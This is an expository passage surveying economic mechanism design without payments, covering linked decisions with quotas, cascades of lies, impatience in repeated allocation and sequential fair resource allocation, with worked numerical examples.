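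### From one decision to two

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) begins with two agents who must choose between two options. An agent that gets its preferred option gains 2 if its preference is strong and 1 if it is weak. Otherwise it gains nothing. Each agent is equally likely to prefer either option, strongly or weakly, and the agents' preferences are independent. The designer wants to maximize the agents' total gain.

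If the agents agree, which happens half the time, the total averages 3. If they disagree, compliant agents let the one with the stronger preference win. The total is then 1 if both preferences are weak and 2 otherwise, so it averages 1.75. The benchmark is therefore (3 + 1.75)/2 = 2.375.

Strategic agents would always claim a strong preference, so the best the designer can do is hold a vote and toss a coin if the agents disagree. A disagreement then yields 1.5 on average, so V is 2.25 and the gap is 0.125.

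Suppose the agents face two such decisions at once. Each agent names its preferred option in both and marks exactly one decision as the one it feels strongly about. If they disagree on a decision that only one of them marked, that agent wins. If both or neither marked it, the designer tosses a coin. Since the other agent is equally likely to mark either decision, marking a decision raises an agent's chance of winning a disagreement over it from 1/4 to 3/4. An agent with one strong and one weak preference therefore marks the strong one. The expected total rises to 2.3125 per decision, which halves the gap.

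The rest of the gap comes from agents who have two strong preferences or two weak ones, and so must misstate one of them. This happens less, as a share of all decisions, when agents have more decisions and must mark exactly half of them:

| Decisions linked | Expected total per decision | Gap per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2.313 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 2.344 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 2.365 | 0.010 |

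For large numbers of decisions K, the gap is about 0.1/√K.

### The limit theorem

Jackson and Sonnenschein's general mechanism works the same way. Each agent reports a type for each of K decisions, and must report each type in proportion to its probability. If a type has probability 1/4, for instance, an agent facing 100 decisions must report it exactly 25 times. The designer then applies the target plan to every decision as if the reports were true.

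Their theorem has four premises:

- The decisions are copies of one problem, and an agent's utility is the sum of its utilities from each.
- There are finitely many types. They are independent across agents and decisions, and the designer knows their distribution.
- Each agent's utility depends only on its own type and the outcome.
- The target plan is efficient for the agents, meaning that no other plan would raise one agent's expected utility without lowering another's.

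As the number of linked decisions, K, grows, the mechanism has equilibria in which the share of decisions that agents lie about and the probability of a wrong outcome in any decision both go to zero. Every equilibrium also gives the agents utilities close to those of the target plan, so the designer doesn't have to rely on the agents playing a particular one. An agent who is as honest as the quota permits gets close to its target utility whatever the others do.

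The proof combines the law of large numbers with an argument about swaps:

1. With many decisions, an agent's types almost always occur about as often as the quota requires, so the quota forces few lies.
2. Any further lies can only rearrange the agent's reports, such as claiming a strong preference where it has a weak one and the reverse elsewhere.
3. A rearrangement doesn't change how often the other agents face each report, so their expected utilities stay the same.
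4. If the rearrangement helped the liar, the designer could have built it into the plan and made one agent better off at nobody's expense. But the plan was already efficient, so no such rearrangement exists.

With three or more agents, two could coordinate their reports against a third. Jackson and Sonnenschein's full mechanism therefore checks whether each group's reports look independent of everyone else's, and replaces reports that fail this check with random ones.

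Quotas can conflict with voluntary participation. Suppose a seller and a buyer bargain over 500 objects, and the seller's value for each is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. A seller who valued every object at 0.7 or more would still have to claim 0.1 for 100 of them, and would expect to lose. Jackson and Sonnenschein let each trader reject the whole package after seeing the result. Traders who could reject objects one at a time might lie about some of them and then refuse the bad deals. Rejections of the whole package become rare as the number of objects grows, so the traders approach the efficient outcome that Myerson and Satterthwaite showed to be impossible for a single object. According to *A note on linked bargaining*, the efficiency loss shrinks exponentially in the number of objects if traders have a richer set of reports.

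People seem able to play such mechanisms. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) cites a 2012 laboratory test in which Engelmann and Grimm found that subjects achieved nearly all of the predicted efficiency gains.

### What the designer may want

The swap argument depends on the plan being efficient for the agents. When it isn't, quotas may be unable to approach the designer's benchmark. For example, the employer discussed earlier wants to give each of three types of worker its second-best shift, because each type is most productive there. Suppose a single worker's type varies from week to week, and each type is equally likely. He can report type 2 whenever he is type 1, type 3 whenever he is type 2, and type 1 whenever he is type 3. He then always gets his favourite shift and still meets the quota, which controls how often he makes each report but not when.

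Efficiency for the agents is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an instructor wants to give every student an A, while the university wants only the best quarter to get one. The university's plan is inefficient for the instructor, the only agent. But if the instructor cares most about giving As to the best students, a quota of one A for every four students gives the instructor a reason to grade honestly.

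Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, show that the exact condition is cyclical monotonicity. Under the theorem's other premises, quotas can therefore approach a plan if and only if payments could make agents report honestly under that plan in a single decision. Combining payments with linked decisions doesn't make any more plans achievable. But quotas have an advantage for a designer who counts payments as a cost, since they leave no information rent to pay.

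### Small numbers and wrong quotas

Ball and Kattwinkel also bound the loss for a finite number of decisions. If agent i has mᵢ types, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most

(1/(2√K)) · Σᵢ (mᵢ − 1)^(3/2)

For example, suppose a regulator limits how many of a doctor's 100 patients can receive a painkiller, and each patient either needs it or doesn't. The bound is 5%, so on average at most five patients get the wrong treatment. With four types of patient instead of two, the bound rises to 26%, and the doctor would need 2,700 patients to bring it back to 5%.

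Having more types can increase the error because one forced lie can cause others. Suppose an instructor must give one A, one B, one C and one D to four students who deserve B, C, D and D. One lie would be enough if a D student received the A. But an instructor who thinks good grades matter more for better students would rather move three students up by one grade each. Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies" and show that it can multiply the unavoidable error by up to the number of types minus one.

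Jackson and Sonnenschein defined approximate honesty as telling as few lies as the quota allows, which rules out such cascades. The *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrects this definition by allowing more lies. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of linked decisions, K, grows, so the theorem still holds.

A larger sample doesn't correct a quota based on the wrong distribution. If 30% of patients need the painkiller and the quota is 29%, some patients who need it will go without, however many the doctor treats. But Ball and Kattwinkel calculate that when the doctor has many patients, a quota one percentage point too low leads to the wrong treatment for fewer than 2% of them.

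More sophisticated ways of linking decisions don't remove this sensitivity. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, with one agent, a linking mechanism can approach the same plan for a whole range of distributions only if the plan always gives the agent its favourite of the available outcomes. If the designer allowed a range of quotas, the agent would choose whichever end of the range suited it. If the designer used some decisions to estimate the distribution, the agent would have a reason to lie in those decisions. A price avoids this problem. If an agent values each object at either $1 or $3, it will buy exactly the objects it values at $3 when the price is $2, however many there are.

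Quotas can, however, protect the designer against wrong beliefs among the agents. Suppose two committee members vote left, centre or right on many issues. Opposite votes cancel out to produce the centre, and a centre vote defers to the other member. A member who wants the centre but expects her colleague to vote right will vote left to offset him. If each member must cast a third of their votes for each position, she knows he will vote left as often as right, whatever she believes about his views, so she has no reason to offset his votes.

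### Impatience

When decisions are spread over time, a quota deters exaggeration only if agents care enough about later decisions. In the example with two options, suppose the second decision comes a year after the first, and agents don't yet know what they will want then. Each agent still has one mark, which raises the agent's chance of winning a disagreement by one half whether it is used now or saved for next year, when the preference will be worth 1.5 on average.

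Let δ be the value today of one unit of utility next year. An agent with a weak preference now will save the mark if 1.5δ is more than 1, so δ must exceed 2/3. If agents are less patient, they all use the mark immediately and the designer learns nothing about how strong their preferences are. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the gap almost closes if there are enough decisions and the agents are patient enough for that number of decisions.

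Later work measures how fast the gap closes when a planner repeatedly allocates one resource, such as time on a shared computer, and wants to give it to whichever agent values it most. With a single allocation and no payments, every agent would claim the highest possible value. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, note that the planner can then do no better than choose the agent with the highest expected value. For example, if two agents each value the resource at 1 or 2 with equal odds, the planner gets 1.5 on average, compared with 1.75 if it could always choose the agent with the higher value.

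Their mechanism for repeated allocation keeps a running balance for each agent, equal to the utility the agent can expect in future. In each period the planner multiplies each agent's reported value by a weight that depends on the balances, and gives the resource to the agent with the highest result. A higher report improves an agent's chance of getting the resource now but reduces its balance, which lowers its weight in later periods. The planner sets these reductions so that reporting honestly is each agent's best choice in every period.

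Let γ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of utility next period. For two agents whose values are continuous, with densities that are neither zero nor unbounded, Balseiro and colleagues show that the average gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, and that no mechanism makes it shrink faster. With quotas, the gap shrinks no faster than √(1 − γ). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the gap becomes about 100 times smaller at the first rate and about 10 times smaller at the second. Quotas are less efficient because they rigidly limit the number of claims, while the balances adjust to what has happened so far.

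Blanchard and Jaillet, in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, extend the analysis to any number of agents and to other distributions of values. They find that the gap per period shrinks at these rates:

| Agents' values | Endless periods, discount factor γ | T periods, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded distribution | √(1 − γ) or faster | 1/√T or faster |
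| Discrete, with few ties | √(1 − γ) | 1/√T |
| Continuous, with densities bounded above and below | 1 − γ | 1/T, up to logarithmic factors |
| Frequent ties for the highest value | exponentially fast in 1/√(1 − γ), or faster | 1/T, up to logarithmic factors |

Ties help because the planner can use them to reward or penalise agents without losing any value. When two agents both value the resource at 2, for example, the planner can give it to the one with the larger balance. But if one agent values it at 1 or 3 and the other always values it at 2, favouring the agent with the lower value always loses 1. With continuous values, near-ties are common, so the planner can often favour an agent with little loss.

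With a fixed number of periods T, the gap generally can't shrink faster than 1/T, because the planner has no future allocation to offer in the last period. In some cases, though, there is no gap even with a single period. For example, suppose the first agent values the resource at either zero or at least 5, and the second never values it at more than 5. The planner can offer it to the first agent and then, if that agent has no use for it, to the second.

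A simpler scheme gives agents a fixed budget of artificial currency to bid with. Blanchard and Jaillet cite a result by Gorokh and colleagues that the gap then shrinks like 1/T, even when values are discrete. This is consistent with the slower rate in the table because agents in that scheme can still gain a little by lying.

### Agents who ask only once

A relief organisation may visit each hospital only once before its supplies run out. It then cannot use payments or later allocations to discourage hospitals from exaggerating their needs. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) studies this problem.

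In their model, a planner with a limited stock visits agents in a fixed order. Each agent privately knows its need, d, which is drawn from a known distribution. The planner announces how the allocation will depend on the agent's report, hears the report, and hands over an amount x that it can't take back. An agent gains from each unit up to its need and loses α for each unit beyond it, since excess supplies are a burden to store or discard.

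The planner wants to meet a similar share of each agent's need. With two agents, it maximises the average of the smaller of two shares: the share of the first agent's need that it meets and the share of the second's that it then expects to meet. With more agents, it makes the same comparison at each visit.

The ideal rule for compliant agents gives strategic ones a reason to exaggerate. For example, if the rule gives 0.2 to an agent that reports a need of 0.3, and 0.3 to one that reports 0.5, a strategic agent that needs 0.3 would report 0.5.

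Salamat and colleagues show that every deterministic incentive-compatible rule is equivalent to a menu of amounts, from which each agent gets the one it likes best. The simplest such rule is a cap, which gives agents whatever they ask for up to a limit. With two agents, a cap is optimal if α is small enough. For example, if the density of the first agent's need never falls as the need rises, a cap is optimal for α as high as 1.

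When excess supplies are more of a burden, the planner may do better by leaving a gap in the menu. In an example with α = 10 and a stock of 0.45, the best cap is about 0.169 and gives an objective of about 0.35. The planner can raise this to 0.37 by offering any amount up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176. An agent that needs 0.1 then takes 0.071, because 0.176 would be far too much. Under the cap it would have taken the full 0.1, so the planner saves the difference for the next agent.

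To measure what strategic behaviour costs, Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 scenarios with three agents, varying the distribution of needs, the stock and α. They compared three values of the planner's objective:

- the benchmark, in which the planner uses the ideal rule and agents report honestly;
- the naive value, in which the planner announces the same rule but agents report whatever suits them;
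- the value of the best incentive-compatible rule.

The loss from ignoring strategic behaviour is the benchmark minus the naive value. It averaged 36.4% when the stock was 40% of total expected need, and 34.0% when it was 60%. The loss was smaller at the extremes. When supplies are very scarce, the ideal rule gives little even to agents that report a large need, and when supplies are plentiful, it gives everyone enough anyway.

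The best incentive-compatible rule recovered part of this loss. With α at 0.1, its average gain over the naive value was 12.01% when needs varied little and 7.92% when they varied a lot. When needs varied a lot, raising α to 5 increased the gain to 8.49%. These gains are averages over all levels of scarcity, while the 36.4% is for a single level, so subtracting them from it would not give the remaining gap at that level.

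Salamat and colleagues attribute the effect of α to the way the planner deters exaggeration. The planner gives some agents more than they asked for, so that an agent with a smaller need would not want to imitate them. When agents dislike excess supplies more, the planner has to make fewer of these oversized allocations and has more left for later agents.
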